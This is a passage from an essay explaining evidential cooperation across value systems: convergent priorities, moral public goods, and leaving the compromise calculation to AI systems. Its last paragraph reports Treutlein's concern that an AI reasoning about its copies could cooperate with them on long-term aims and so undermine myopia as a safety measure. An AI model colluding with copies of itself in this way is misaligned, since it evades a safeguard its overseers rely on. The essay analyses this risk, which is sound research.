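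Suppose there are 100 traders, including 10 Complicatedists who would each create 1 unit for their own values without trade. Under the compromise, all 10 work on the popular project, while 10 other traders could each create 5 units for Complicatedism if they noticed the opportunity. Complicatedism gets 50 units if all 10 notice, but it does worse than without trade if fewer than two do (own calculation), even though everybody is doing something that the compromise objective counts as good. Gloor therefore recommends judging the rules people follow rather than calling particular projects good for cooperation, since a good project still does harm if people choose it when they could have done something much better.

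### Working on what many value systems already want

Under the safest rules, traders choose projects that serve both their own values and others', which Gloor calls convergent priorities. If value systems A, B, C and D all benefit from one project, their holders can work on it even though none of them would have ranked it first. Gloor thinks such rules are harder to get wrong than rules that have people work on causes they don't care about.

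Suppose a trader in the running example can put her whole budget into a project that creates 0.9 units for A and 0.9 for B. An A-holder who does so gives up 10% of what she could have created for A, compared with 29% if she splits her resources evenly. The project benefits A as long as her choice affects the probability that a B-holder joins by more than 0.11 times as much as it affects the probability that an A-holder joins. The threshold for the even split was 0.414 (own calculations). Doubts about correlation and errors in the weights therefore matter much less for this project.

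Projects like this don't produce very large gains. Forethought points out that when two value systems are both linear in resources, a project that serves both almost perfectly can at most double what they get. A hundredfold gain would require a project that is nearly ideal for 100 value systems at once, and such projects rarely exist.

Its 2026 essay presents moral public goods as more promising. Many people value these goods a little for moral reasons, although each person cares more about something of her own. In the earlier example of a million people choosing between simulations of themselves and a shared good, errors in the weights hardly matter. Under equal weights, a galaxy used for the shared good adds a million units to the compromise objective, and a galaxy used for simulations adds a thousand. A person could give her own values a thousand times too much weight and still choose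 the shared good (own calculation).

People who can communicate have trouble funding such goods because each would rather let the others contribute. Forethought argues that ECL removes this temptation, since someone who keeps her galaxy for herself should expect agents who decide as she does to keep theirs. Even a world dictator would have a reason to fund shared goods. In the example, doing so is worth her while if more than a thousand correlated agents value the shared good for every one who shares her private goal. Forethought's authors disagree about the size of this ratio because they disagree about how strongly an agent's values correlate with how it makes decisions. DiGiovanni's objection to ECL concerns the same question.

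The argument also depends on people's preferences. Many people seem to give a fixed share of their income to charity and wouldn't give more if their gift became a million times as effective. Traders also might not settle on the most widely shared good. Forethought imagines 10 billion people, of whom a billion are nationalists of one country. Each nationalist values a unit spent on the nation at 0.01 and a unit spent on the universal good at 0.0001. Cooperating with a billion fellow nationalists is therefore worth 10 million to each of them, while cooperating with all 10 billion people is worth 1 million. Traders who estimate the size of such groups differently could end up in different coalitions, as in the earlier example of three holders choosing partners.

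People with unusual values gain least from this, and other groups might use their cooperation to produce things the minority dislikes, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers. Oesterheld adds that an agent may care mainly about its own idiosyncratic goals until it has satisfied them, as most people put their own well-being first until it reaches some level, and that simply shifting resources towards shared concerns would treat such an agent badly. A rule that favours convergent priorities therefore protects most traders against their own mistakes by neglecting the Complicatedists.

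### Leaving the estimate to successors

Traders can also postpone the calculation. Besides the work on cooperative AI mentioned earlier, Oesterheld recommends researching ECL and spreading the idea. These are useful as long as somebody will later be able to learn what distant traders value.

He considers two ways of involving AI. One is for designers to give a system the compromise objective directly, by instructing it to find the traders in its model of the world, work out their goals and add them up. He thinks this is about as hard as specifying the goals of humans. But if the theory behind ECL is mistaken, such a system would keep serving aliens' goals with no benefit to us, which would be much worse than giving it our own values.

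Oesterheld prefers the alternative of building a system that reasons well about decisions and letting it discover the compromise for itself. The system could correct our mistakes about the weights, and if it found that no distant traders exist, it could stop spending resources on them. Its designers wouldn't necessarily program in a decision theory, because how it reasons may follow from other choices about its architecture. Oesterheld could imagine work on this being among the most effective things altruists can do.

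Oesterheld argues that designers would still have to give the system the right values. Every system that joins the compromise ends up with the same objective, but the weights in that objective depend on what the participants originally value. If there are m equally powerful civilisations, each one's choice of values shifts the objective of all m systems by 1/m, which adds up to as much influence as it had over its own system before. Oesterheld isn't certain of this argument. He also suggests that if designers can't give a system the values they want, they should try to give it values that are easy to trade with.

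Whether to wait depends on how likely the successors are to cooperate and to keep the trader's values. In the earlier example, traders who were only a tenth as effective at helping others as at helping themselves gained 0.5% from trade, while fully informed traders would gain 41%. If both sides can save their resources without loss, waiting is better as long as successors are at least 1.2% likely to cooperate. But if there is also a 10% chance that successors will abandon the trader's values altogether, the chance that they cooperate has to exceed 28% (own calculations).

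The required probability may be hard to reach, because creating AI with the intended goals is difficult. Oesterheld adds that people may give a system the values they apply to their own surroundings. Those values could differ from what they want for distant places and from what distant traders want here. A system that investigates its bargaining position before committing to cooperate may also decide it would do better to stay out, as agent 1 would after learning that the cake was vanilla.

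Treutlein warns that promoting ECL could make other risks from advanced AI worse. He cites an essay on myopia, the idea of making AI systems safer by having them care only about the task in front of them. A system that treats its choices as evidence about those of its copies might cooperate with them on longer-term aims, which would undermine this safeguard. He leaves open whether humans or a superintelligent AI could make useful progress on estimating what distant traders value.
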